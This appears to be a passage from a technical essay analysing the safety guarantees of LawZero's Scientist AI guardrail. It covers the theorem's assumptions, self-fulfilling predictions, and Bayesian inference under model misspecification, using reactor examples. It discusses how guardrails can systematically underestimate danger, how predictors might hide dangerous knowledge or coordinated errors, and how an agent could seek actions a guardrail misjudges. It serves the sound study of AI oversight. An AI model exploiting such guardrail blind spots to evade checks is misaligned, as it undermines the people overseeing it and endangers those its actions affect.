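Suppose that one dimension in a hundred matters, and that a predictor is dangerous if at least 2 per cent of its error falls in those dimensions. The upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor is then about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ with a million dimensions, but 0.14 with a thousand. So the result depends mainly on how many independent ways a network can be wrong. Bengio and co-authors warn that the advantage can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

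Bengio and co-authors expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training rewards danger, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. But among predictors with equal loss, training favours those it can reach easily, and nobody knows whether dangerous predictors are over-represented among them. To test this, they propose comparing predictors with similar loss and checking whether quantities available to the training algorithm, such as gradients, can be used to identify the dangerous ones. If so, C_bad could be large.

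R_shell would probably not be small for the reactor, because a single underestimate of the risk from a failing pump can cause an explosion without any coordination.

### Safety relative to the posterior

The theorem measures danger by the posterior, not by the true world. If the guardrail allowed the increase in feed rate when the pump was about to seize, a predictor that had reported the posterior correctly would not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. They say their theorems do not settle whether the data are sufficient to reveal the relevant hazards.

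They also assume realizability, here for causal models, and justify it by the expressive power of natural language, mathematics and code. They further assume that nobody chose the data or the prior to steer the posterior towards harm. Their analysis does not cover deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, or agents built on top of a predictor.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior has the symmetry that consequence invariance requires | Proved |
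| Confident errors become rare with enough training | Proved, if the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will receive |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| R_shell is small | Argued from geometry and examples |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the absence of rewards for consequences |
| The predictor interprets factual statements as people intend them | Assumed, with informal support |
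| A guardrail using the exact posterior keeps total risk within the chosen limit | Assumed, and developers must check it for each deployment |

The last assumption is necessary because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. If each answer adds just under 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and the additions accumulate, a thousand answers could add almost 10. That would turn a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2 per cent.

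A simpler result does not depend on the claims about R_shell and C_bad. If the predictor converges to the posterior and the last assumption in the table holds, the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. This result does not cover any predictor deployed after finite training.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A harm estimate can change the risk it describes. Suppose the reactor's operator relaxes after reading an estimate below 0.005, which makes the probability of harm 0.02, but watches the gauges closely after reading a higher one, which makes it 0.001. No estimate is then correct once the operator has read it, because reporting either probability produces the other.

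Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to release a value *q* that the predictor would still give if it were told the scaffold was releasing *q*. If no such value exists, the scaffold can choose the value with the smallest mismatch. For this operator, that value is 0.005, which overstates the resulting risk by 0.004.

To keep the predictor from learning to make its own answers come true, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask it only hypothetical questions during training, of the form "How likely would the event be if the answer were *q*?" The predictor gives an estimate for many values of *q*, and training never rewards it for choosing one of them. They call the accuracy of these estimates an open problem. One difficulty is that only one answer is released in a given situation, so the data rarely show what a different answer would have caused.

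More than one predicted probability may also be self-fulfilling. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. Announcing either 0.1 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. The same is true of 0.8, but it is unstable. Bengio and co-authors let the scaffold choose among such values by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig objects that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for choosing.

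Heitzig instead proposes that the system report a set of values fixed in advance by a mathematical rule. This is the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on any part of it. For simple questions, under a mild assumption, it can be the interval between the probability of success if the system gave no answer and the value someone would reach by asking repeatedly, each time taking the effect of the last answer into account. If the start-up would succeed with probability 0.3 without an answer, repeated asking would lead down to 0.1, and the system would report the interval from 0.1 to 0.3.

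This removes the choice but does not make the answer cautious. The interval leaves out 0.9, which would be the most important value if the question were about harm instead of success. Heitzig also gives a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value. In this example, its interval would run from at most 0.1 to at least 0.9, so it would be of little use to the founder.

### Criticism and replies

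*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a model to output what it internally represents as true. A predictor might represent a danger in its weights without expressing it. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to write out its reasons in ordinary language, and that the probabilities of those statements affect the final answer, so an explanation that does not support its conclusion increases the training loss. They acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, since some knowledge may never be put into words. They then use the theorem to argue that hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only if it produces a coordinated pattern of errors.

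The LessWrong post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticises the earlier proposal, arguing that Scientist AI, if it succeeded, would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method for building it would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons.

The first objection has become more relevant because Bengio now wants to turn the predictor into an agent. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, the predictor would estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and the agent would use these estimates to choose actions. Bengio says similar mathematics can provide the same kind of guarantee for such an agent. The published theorem does not cover this kind of agent, which could exploit the predictor's errors like any other planner.

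Wiblin also raises the concern that Scientist AI may not be sound in practice and may arrive too late, since frontier models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio replies that the method can reuse most existing data and training techniques, and that a guardrail for other companies' agents would be useful long before a full replacement. He adds that, with so much at stake, it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems.

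According to Wiblin, LawZero has raised about $35 million, while training a frontier-scale model from scratch would cost billions. Reusing existing models would save the most money, but it conflicts with the safety argument. The theorem counts dangerous predictors among randomly initialised networks, and Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. If developers fine-tuned one, they would start from a network that had already learned to imitate people. R_shell would then have to describe a different starting population, and the argument that a random network has no coherent goals would no longer apply. Bengio and colleagues do think such experiments could provide evidence that the training method improves safety and accuracy.

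LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the theorem a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". But it also says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That holds at most for the danger of hidden goals, since an accurate predictor can still help someone who wants to cause harm.

### Results up to December 2026

LawZero appears to have published no test results from a working Scientist AI. The July paper contains no experiments on one and leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had about 40 employees that month. They were working towards a guardrail that could be attached to existing models, but had not decided what the final product would be. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker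 NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that estimates how harmful other AI systems' actions would be and blocks those above a threshold. It gave no error rates and did not compare the guardrail with those that companies already use.

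## When no hypothesis in the model class is true

Every bound so far, including LawZero's, assumes realizability, which hardly anyone would claim holds exactly for a chemical plant. The three hypotheses about the reactor leave out a blocked vent line, and even a class of a million hypotheses would leave something out. Bayes' rule still assigns credences to the hypotheses in such a class, and whether the result is safe depends on which hypotheses receive them.

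### Credence gathers on the closest hypothesis

As Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, the posterior under certain conditions ends up inside a set that depends on the model class, the prior and the actual distribution of the data. For i.i.d. data, this set consists of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Write KL(*h*) for the divergence between the truth and hypothesis *h*. The logarithm of the ratio of two credences, P(*g* | *D*) / P(*h* | *D*), then changes on average by

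KL(*h*) − KL(*g*)

with each observation. If *g* is closer to the truth, the ratio grows without limit, so the hypothesis with the smallest divergence wins even if none is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much larger classes, where the speed depends on the size of the class and on how much prior weight lies near the closest hypotheses.

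Berk found that the posterior need not converge when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses give heads a probability of 0.25 and 0.75. Each head triples the odds in favour of the 0.75 hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. After a thousand flips, an excess of 32 heads over tails is ordinary, and it turns even odds into odds of about two quadrillion to one in favour of a false hypothesis. If the flips continue, tails will eventually lead by as much, and the odds will favour the other hypothesis just as strongly.

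Bengio and colleagues suggest that the closest hypotheses can replace the true one in their result for independent data, with their total credence then tending to 1. This is correct for credence, but it changes the meaning of the bound on harm. The bound's proof compares the most cautious hypothesis with whichever hypothesis comes to dominate the posterior. After the substitution, the bound limits the probability of harm under the closest hypothesis, but not the probability under the true hypothesis, which is the one that people near the reactor face.

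### A best-fitting model that is unsafe

Suppose a company runs many identical reactors and records one observation per reactor-hour. The true probability of an explosion in any hour is 0.0001, because of a rare valve fault. Model X omits the fault but is otherwise exact. It describes the pressure as a bell curve with the safe limit six standard deviations above the average, which gives an explosion a probability of about 0.000000001. Model Y has the right probability of an explosion but loses 0.01 nats per observation on everyday data. Forecasting temperatures 0.14°C too high would cause the same loss if readings had a standard deviation of 1°C.

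The KL divergence of X comes entirely from the explosion:

0.0001 × ln(0.0001 / 0.000000001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999 / 0.999999999) ≈ 0.00105

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an explosion per hour (truth: 0.0001) | 0.000000001 | 0.0001 |
| Loss on everyday data, in nats per observation | 0 | 0.01 |
| Loss from misjudging explosions | 0.00105 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the truth | 0.00105 | 0.01 |

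X is closer to the truth than Y by 0.00895 nats of KL divergence per observation. After 1,000 observations, its expected lead is 8.95 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7,700. The best-fitting model therefore understates the danger by a factor of 100,000. KL divergence weights each error by how often the event occurs, so an error about a rare catastrophe adds little to the total. X would still fit better than Y even if it put the probability of an explosion at 10⁻⁴⁷.

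Most runs look worse than the expected value suggests. In about 90 per cent of them, no explosion happens in the first 1,000 hours, and the odds then favour X by about 24,000 to one. If one explosion happens, the odds favour Y by about four to one, but they favour X again after about 140 more ordinary hours. Even if the company had an explosion every 10,000 hours for ever, the credence in Y would still tend to zero.

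If X and Y had equal priors and X led by a factor of 7,700, the average probability of an explosion would be about 0.000000014, roughly 7,000 times too low. The cautious bound for independent data would at first be 0.0001, which is correct, because Y would still have the larger product of credence and harm. But after about 1,300 observations, X can be expected to lead by a factor of more than 100,000, and the bound drops to 0.000000001.

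The plausible set only delays this. With α = 0.00001, Y drops out at about the same time. Each further tenfold reduction in α keeps Y in the set for only about 260 more observations, so even with α = 10⁻¹⁴, Y would drop out after about 3,600. The theorem does not apply here, because its proof needs the probabilities of the true hypothesis to cancel. Suppose X stands in for the true hypothesis, with a credence of one half and so an inverse credence *W* of 2. An explosion, which has probability 0.0001, would raise *W* to about 100,000. The expected value of *W* after the next observation is therefore about 12, but the proof requires it to be at most 2.

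X's underestimate of the explosion risk doesn't matter for a single decision with a threshold of 0.01, since the true risk of 0.0001 is well below the threshold. It matters when exposure accumulates. Over 10,000 hours, the probability of at least one explosion is 63 per cent, but under X it is one in 100,000. An engineer who tested X against the log would find nothing wrong before the first explosion, because X's everyday forecasts are exact.

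### Confidence in the wrong answer

A misspecified posterior can also be too narrow. Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior for a correct model with a few smoothly varying parameters approaches a bell curve as data accumulate, and the curve's width matches how much the best estimate varies from one data set to the next. An interval that contains 95 per cent of the credence therefore contains the true value in about 95 per cent of data sets, which is one of the main reasons for trusting Bayesian intervals.

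In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved that a misspecified posterior still approaches a bell curve, now centred near the parameter value closest to the truth. But its width no longer matches the variation of the estimate. For a single parameter and *n* observations, the two variances are

posterior: 1 / (*nV*)  actual: *J* / (*nV*²)

Here *V* measures how sharply the KL divergence curves upward at its minimum, and *J* is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood there. If the model is correct, *J* equals *V* and the two expressions agree.

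In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model assumes the wrong amount of noise. Suppose the controller estimates an average pressure and assumes that readings scatter by 1 bar, but they actually scatter by 3. Then *V* is 1 and *J* is 9, so the interval is a third as wide as it should be. It contains the true average in only 49 per cent of data sets, however many readings the controller takes. If the readings actually scattered by half a bar, the interval would almost always contain the true average. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) confirms that the error can also go in either direction for models with several layers of parameters. Misspecification can therefore make the posterior overconfident or underconfident, and the posterior itself doesn't show which.

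In this example the interval at least has the right centre. If the closest hypothesis is wrong about the quantity itself, more data shrink the interval around a wrong value. An August 2026 experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured this effect in a certificate for teams of AI agents. It simulated three components that each succeed on 60 per cent of missions, with any two succeeding together on 46.5 per cent. The certificate fits a standard statistical model in which one shared random factor links the components, subtracts a margin for sampling error, and reports a floor for the probability that all three succeed. The floor should lie at or below the true probability in 95 per cent of cases.

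The missions come from two distributions with the same success rates for single components and for pairs. In the first, the fitted model is correct, and all three components succeed with probability 0.392. In the second, the true probability is 0.330, but the fitted model still converges to 0.392. Each figure below is the share of 200 simulated data sets in which the floor was valid.

| Missions | Fitted model correct | Fitted model wrong |
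|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The gap of 0.062 between the model and the truth stays the same, while the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of missions, by a factor of about 2.8 between 250 and 2,000. The certificate uses repeated resampling of the data instead of a Bayesian posterior, but a posterior that narrows around the wrong value fails in the same way.

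No test of single or paired success rates could have revealed the problem, but counting how often all three components succeeded would have, because 2,000 missions are easily enough to distinguish a rate of 0.33 from 0.39. A guardrail against explosions can rarely be tested this way, because the explosions would have to happen before they could be counted.

### When even the closest hypothesis does not win

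*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) gives a simple regression problem in which Bayesian inference fails to find the closest hypothesis at realistic sample sizes, although Berk's result suggests that it would with enough data. Each data point depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, the input *x* is a random number between −1 and 1, and the output *y* is pure noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The model class contains polynomials up to degree 50, and every hypothesis assumes the same amount of noise at every *x*.

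That assumption is false, because the points at zero have no noise. The closest hypothesis is still the flat line *y* = 0, which describes the average output correctly, and the prior gives flat lines substantial weight. Yet after 100 points the posterior's average was a wavy curve that predicted new outputs badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, which lie exactly on the flat line, ordinary Bayesian updating worked well.

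Grünwald and van Ommen explain that a mixture of bad hypotheses can fit better than any single good one, which they call *hypercompression*. Many wavy curves that agree near zero and disagree elsewhere together make a forecast that is narrow near zero and broad elsewhere. This resembles the uneven noise that no single hypothesis can express. Because the mixture fits well, Bayes' rule puts the credence on these curves, even though each is far from the truth.

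Grünwald and van Ommen's longer 2014 report, under the same title, tests the effect of adding hypotheses by comparing model classes with 50 and 100 input variables, only four of which affect the output. When the noise assumption was false, the posterior eventually recovered but needed many more observations with 100 variables. Until it recovered, its expected errors were also smaller than its actual errors. When the noise assumption was correct, the extra variables made hardly any difference.

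Grünwald and van Ommen describe the example as "evilly chosen", but they also point to several real data sets on which a repaired version of Bayes' rule clearly outperformed the standard one. Their results suggest that the posterior would never recover with infinitely many variables, though they have not proved this. Guardrail designers who suspect misspecification will usually enlarge the model class, but a larger class that is still wrong can take longer to learn.

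### Changing how credences update

The repair starts by raising every likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule, which flattens the credences. Statisticians call the result a *tempered posterior*. The right power depends on the unknown truth, so Grünwald developed *SafeBayes*, which chooses it from the data. For each candidate power, SafeBayes goes through the observations in order and computes the average loss that hypotheses drawn at random from the current posterior would incur in predicting the next observation. It picks the power with the smallest total loss. Standard Bayesian methods score the forecast of the whole mixture, so a mixture of bad curves can score well. SafeBayes prevents this by scoring each curve separately.

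In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted very well. In the larger experiments, it was slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Supplementary material* lists SafeBayes's limitations. The proof that it finds the closest hypothesis assumes that likelihood ratios stay below a fixed bound, and applies only to an average of all the posteriors computed so far. The chosen power can also depend on the order of the data.

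Success would not help with the reactors, because the closest hypothesis is X. Tempering only slows the shift of probability from Y to X. At a power of 0.1, the data favor X over Y by a factor of only 2.4 after 1,000 observations, but by a factor of 7,700 after 10,000. A power that keeps shrinking as data arrive could keep Y in the plausible set indefinitely, but it would never rule out other false hypotheses either. Grünwald and van Ommen also treat a power well below 1 as a sign that the model needs changing. That is useful when the model fits everyday data badly, as with the polynomials, but X fits everyday data perfectly.

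*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews these methods and notes that collecting more data generally cannot fix a wrong model. A *Gibbs posterior* instead changes what counts as a good fit, by replacing the log-likelihood with any loss function suited to the task. A designer could score the reactor models only on whether an explosion occurred, and ignore temperatures. After 1,000 hours without an explosion, X would lead Y by only about 1.1 to one, so Y would remain plausible and the cautious bound would be right. The first explosion would then favour Y by 100,000 to one.

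This works here because Y is available and the designer knows which event matters. But it also discards the vibration readings that distinguish a pump in good condition from a failing one, so it keeps far-fetched hypotheses about explosions along with Y.

Some of the losses in Jewson's review would make a guardrail less safe. Statisticians often use losses that limit the influence of any single surprising observation, so that a few outliers cannot upset the result. But an explosion is an outlier, so these losses would limit its influence too. Under Bayes' rule, an explosion reduces X's log-odds over Y by 11.5 nats. If the method capped the effect of each observation at 3 nats, X would still lead by about 1,200 to one after an explosion in its first 1,000 hours.

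*Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, by McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), goes further and changes what the credences are for. Ordinary Bayesian updating is equivalent to choosing the weights *Q* that minimise

Σ *Q*(*h*) · (average loss of *h*) + KL(*Q*, prior) / *n*

where the last term is the divergence of the weights from the prior. As *n* grows, that term vanishes, and the best choice is to put all the weight on the hypothesis with the smallest loss. McLatchie and co-authors first average the hypotheses' forecasts using the weights *Q*, and then measure the loss of that average. If one hypothesis is true, the weights still gather on it. Otherwise they usually settle on a mixture and stay there, however much data arrives. For the fair coin, the weights would settle at one half each, because that mixture predicts heads with a probability of exactly 0.5.

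The method also helps with X and Y. If Y's everyday error is the 0.14°C shift, the best mixture in the long run gives Y a weight of about 7 per cent. The average probability of an explosion is then about 0.000007, which is still fifteen times too low, but ordinary updating ends up 100,000 times too low. Y would also remain in a plausible set with any α below 0.07, and the highest probability of harm in the set would be correct. But Y's weight settles at 7 per cent only after explosions have occurred at their true rate, and the theorem behind the plausible set is about ordinary credences, so it does not cover these weights.

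If the designers never thought of the valve fault, the class does not contain Y. Every hypothesis then gives an explosion a probability of at most, say, 0.000000001. The same limit applies to the maximum over the plausible set and to any average of the hypotheses, whether the weights come from Bayes' rule, SafeBayes or a predictively oriented posterior. Reweighting can keep a hypothesis that standard updating would have dropped, but it does not help with a danger that no hypothesis describes.

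### A class that contains every program

A natural response is to include every program in the model class, as the Solomonoff prior does. If a computer could calculate the world's probabilities, some program in the class is then true and has a positive prior. The bounds apply, with the extremely small α that such a prior requires.

The class also has a strong guarantee about prediction. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the mixture's total expected loss relative to the truth, over all time, is at most about 1,000 × ln 2, or 693 nats. But a forecaster that treated explosions as X does would lose only 0.00105 nats per hour, so it could continue for about 660,000 reactor-hours, with some 66 explosions, before its total loss reached 693 nats. A real Solomonoff predictor would probably learn much sooner, but the bound does not guarantee this.

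Nobody can run such a predictor, because no general procedure can determine whether a program will eventually produce an output or run forever. Any predictor that a computer can run also leaves out some computable world, by an argument that Hilary Putnam used against Carnap's inductive logic in the 1960s. For any such predictor, there is a computable world that runs the same program at each step and then produces whichever of two outcomes the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor gives each actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least ln 2 nats every time. If its class contained this world with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, its total loss could never exceed about 693 nats. The loss passes that limit by the 1,001st observation, so the class cannot contain this world with that prior, and the same reasoning rules out any other positive prior.

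This case matters in practice because, although a chemical plant does not run its controller's code in order to contradict it, an agent that searches for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates comes fairly close to doing so.

A more practical class contains only programs below some length that finish within some time limit, like the class Cohen and Hutter use for their pessimistic agent. A computer can in principle run every program in such a class, though there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits. Realizability then requires the true program to be fast as well as short. An exact simulation of a plant, down to each turbulent eddy in a pipe, is unlikely to be fast or short. The class may still contain good approximations, but it is then misspecified in the ordinary way, and the closest approximation is not necessarily the safest.

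LawZero's appeal to the expressive power of language, mathematics and code supports only the claim that someone could write down the right hypothesis. The guardrail also needs a prior that gives that hypothesis usable weight, and it needs enough computing power to work out what the hypothesis predicts.

### Reasoners inside the world they model

A predictor's environment may also include the predictor itself, or others like it. Suppose two neighbouring plants share a power supply, and each has a controller that predicts the other's demand. The first controller models the second using a thousand candidate programs, each of which takes one second to run. The second controller works the same way, so it takes a thousand seconds to run, and no one-second program can reproduce it in general. If the engineers allow programs that take a thousand seconds, each controller takes even longer to run and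 remains outside the other's model class.

Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who learn about one another by Bayesian updating eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. One sufficient condition is a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This is realizability applied to the other players' strategies, and it is hard to satisfy because a player who responds optimally to a whole class of strategies usually follows a strategy more complicated than any in the class.

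Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published a formal solution in 2016. Their programs can consult a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs with access to the same oracle will do. The oracle answers at random when no definite answer would be consistent. A Bayesian reasoner with such an oracle belongs to its own model class, which ends the regress. No computer can implement the oracle exactly. Longer and longer computations can approximate it, but we can't know at any finite point how good the approximation is. The result shows that a reasoner with a grain of truth is a consistent idea, but it doesn't help a guardrail that has to decide by a deadline.

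How much this matters depends on the system. A controller that models only pumps and pipes can treat itself as an outside influence, as engineers do now, provided it accounts for how its own actions affect the data it receives. An AI adviser can't treat itself that way if its users, competitors and attackers all react to its answers.

### Can anyone check realizability?

The post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the realizability assumption makes the harm bound circular. Confirming the assumption would require verifying that the model class describes the world correctly in every detail relevant to harm. For a system with open-ended tasks, the post argues, this amounts to verifying that the world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve.

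The objection seems right about open-ended systems but too strong in general. Engineers can know that some hypothesis in a class is true without knowing which one. If they could establish that the cooling system must be sound, fouled or about to lose its pump, they would still not know whether to raise the feed rate, and they could learn something from the bound. Their evidence for the list could come from physics, inspections and component tests, none of which depends on the controller's posterior. In a narrow domain, the theorem therefore turns a claim about which states are possible into a numerical bound. Outside such domains, engineers usually have no independent evidence that the list is complete.

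Data can refute realizability but not confirm it. If every hypothesis predicts the log much worse than it would predict data drawn from itself, the class probably contains no true hypothesis. A good fit shows only that some hypothesis describes what has happened so far, and X would pass that test on most days.

The post describes the mathematical gap as tractable in principle, and cites Bernstein–von Mises results and robust Bayesian inference as partial progress. This seems optimistic, because those results mostly establish where the posterior goes and how wide it is, and a posterior can converge to X. Bengio and co-authors list a more direct approach as an open problem: deriving bounds from partial explanations, much as people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong. No single hypothesis would then have to describe the whole world correctly. Someone would still have to think of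 the valve fault, but could ignore everything about the plant that is irrelevant to it.

### When every prediction is only slightly wrong

The post also says that the bound has no fallback guarantee for a class that is only approximately correct. Bayesian averaging does have one for prediction. The mixture gives any data at least P(*h*) times the probability that hypothesis *h* gives them, so its total loss exceeds that of *h* by at most ln(1/P(*h*)), even if no hypothesis is true. With equal priors on X and Y, the mixture's total loss is at most 0.69 nats higher than that of the better hypothesis. But the better one is usually X, so the mixture can have a small total loss and still make a huge error about explosions.

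A bound on harm needs a stronger kind of closeness. Suppose the class contains a hypothesis *g* that is never far too low: whatever has happened so far, the true probability of each possible observation, and of harm, is at most e^ε times the probability under *g*. The proof behind the plausible set then still works, with a correction. The expected value of the next inverse credence of *g* is at most e^ε times its present value, instead of at most equal to it. Dividing the inverse credence by e^(ε*t*) after *t* observations restores the supermartingale, and Ville's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

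P(*g* | *D*ₜ) ≥ δ · P(*g*) · e^(−ε*t*) for every *t*

If α is below δ · P(*g*) · e^(−ε*n*), then *g* stays in the plausible set for the first *n* observations. During that time, the true probability of harm is at most e^ε times the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the set.

The guarantee now holds only for a limited time. With δ = 0.05, a prior of 0.1 for *g* and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, an ε of 0.001 keeps it valid for about 27,000 observations, or three years of hourly readings. An ε of 0.01 reduces this to less than four months. Designers can extend the period by choosing a smaller α, but it grows only logarithmically as α shrinks, and the guardrail becomes more cautious. Methods that replace each single probability with a set of probabilities allow for such errors within the hypotheses themselves.

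X shows how demanding the condition is. Its average loss is only 0.00105 nats per observation, but its ε is 11.5 because it understates the probability of an explosion by a factor of 100,000. With the same α, a guarantee relying on X would expire after two observations. Average accuracy on past data cannot establish a small ε, because ε depends on the worst prediction, which may concern an event that has never occurred.

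## When the system's own actions decide what it learns

Models X and Y received the same data whatever the company did with its reactors, but a controller sees only the results of the actions it tries. Its behaviour therefore affects which wrong hypothesis fits its data best, and that hypothesis in turn affects its behaviour. This loop changes the evidence about the danger but not the danger itself, whereas a self-fulfilling prediction changes the event it predicts.

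### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Two economists, Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, worked out where such a loop can settle, and published the final version in 2016. Let σ(*a*) be the long-run share of decisions in which the system takes action *a*, and let KL(*a*, *h*) be the KL divergence between the truth and hypothesis *h* for the results of that action. The misfit between *h* and the system's own experience is then

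K(σ, *h*) = Σ σ(*a*) · KL(*a*, *h*), summing over all actions *a*

An action that the system never takes has a weight of zero, so a hypothesis can be completely wrong about it at no cost.

The shares σ form a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if there are credences for which

- only hypotheses with the smallest K(σ, *h*) have any credence, and
- every action that the system takes with a positive share has the highest expected payoff under those credences.

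The first condition comes from Berk's theorem, which Esponda and Pouzo extend to data that depend on actions. Their equilibrium requires beliefs about the results of actions to be only the best that the model class allows, whereas an ordinary Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes and the model class meets mild conditions. They also prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium.

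The main example is a firm that can charge 2 or 10 for its product. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price only 20. The firm assumes demand follows a straight line, but the lines it considers don't include the true one. If it keeps charging 2, the best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price, which would earn 100, so the firm raises its price to 10. Poor sales then change the best-fitting line, and the firm goes back to 2.

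In the only equilibrium, the firm charges the high price one time in 36. The best-fitting line then predicts 6.7 sales at the high price, and the two prices seem equally profitable. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) shows that the firm's share of high prices converges to 1/36, although the firm never stops switching between the two prices. The firm therefore tests the high price infinitely often and still overestimates sales at that price more than threefold.

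### A controller that pools its accidents

A plant can get into the same situation because its model omits one distinction. Suppose a reactor's probability of an accident is 0.0001 per hour at low load and 0.05 per hour at high load, but each hypothesis in the controller's model class has a single accident rate for all loads. The plant runs at low load by default. When customers need more output, a guardrail allows high load if the learned rate is below 0.001.

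If the plant spends a share *f* of its hours at high load, the hypothesis with the smallest misfit gives the average rate over all hours:

(1 − *f*) × 0.0001 + *f* × 0.05

| Share of hours at high load | Learned accident rate | Request for high load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | Allowed |
| 1% | 0.0006 | Allowed |
| 1.8% | 0.0010 | At the limit |
| 5% | 0.0026 | Refused |

If customers need high load in 1 per cent of hours, the learned rate settles at about 0.0006 and the guardrail keeps allowing high load, even though the true risk in those hours is fifty times the limit. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, with actions chosen by the guardrail's rule instead of by highest expected payoff. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo note that their results also cover rules that do not maximise anything, under a continuity condition.

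On average, 10,000 hours of operation include five accidents during the 100 hours at high load and one during the other 9,900. The learned rate matches the overall record, so it would pass a test of average calibration. An engineer who sorted the log by load would quickly see that accidents are concentrated at high load, but updating cannot lead the controller to a hypothesis outside its model class, as Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) note in *Which Misspecifications Persist?*. The plausible set would not help in the long run either, because with enough data every rate left in it would be close to 0.0006.

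Now suppose that customers want high load 5 per cent of the time, and that the guardrail starts with a log of 10,000 hours in which the plant met this demand and had 26 accidents. The learned accident rate is 0.0026 per hour, so the guardrail blocks high load. But hours at low load lower this rate, and after about 17,700 of them, or two years, it falls below 0.001. The guardrail then allows high load again, although high load is no safer than before. From then on the plant alternates between periods when high load is blocked and periods when it is allowed, and its long-run share of high-load hours is about 1.8 per cent.

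### Actions that can keep coming back

In a cycle like this, the system never settles on a single action, but the share of the time it takes each action may still converge. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, showed that if these shares converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, provided that all the best-fitting hypotheses agree about the actions the system takes. Sometimes the shares do not converge.

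*Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) also covers that case. A set of actions is self-justified if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the results of some mixture of actions from the same set. The actions in the largest such set are *rationalizable*. To find them, one starts with every action, removes those that no such belief justifies, and repeats this with the actions that remain. In the plant, allowing and refusing high load are both rationalizable if customers want it 5 per cent of the time, but only allowing it is rationalizable if they want it 1 per cent of the time.

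Esponda and Pouzo prove that, with probability 1, every action the system takes infinitely often is rationalizable. So if no unsafe action is rationalizable, the system eventually stops taking unsafe actions. But the theorem does not limit how many it takes before then, and one may be enough to destroy the plant.

Very small errors can also matter if the system tests less as it becomes more certain. Esponda and Pouzo's chapter describes a result of this kind by Frick, Iijima and Ishii. Suppose a controller tests a pump at an intensity *a* between 0 and 1. A weak pump passes with probability 0.51 + 0.1*a* and a strong one with probability 0.51 + 0.3*a*, but the controller believes the constant in both formulas is 0.50. At full intensity, a weak pump passes 61 per cent of the time. The controller expects 60 per cent from a weak pump and 80 per cent from a strong one, so it learns the truth.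 At an intensity of 0.03, a weak pump passes 51.3 per cent of the time. The controller expects 50.3 per cent from a weak pump and 50.9 per cent from a strong one, so the results are evidence for the wrong hypothesis. If the controller always tests more lightly as it becomes more certain, it can stay convinced that the pump is strong but not that it is weak.

### Language models as misspecified learners

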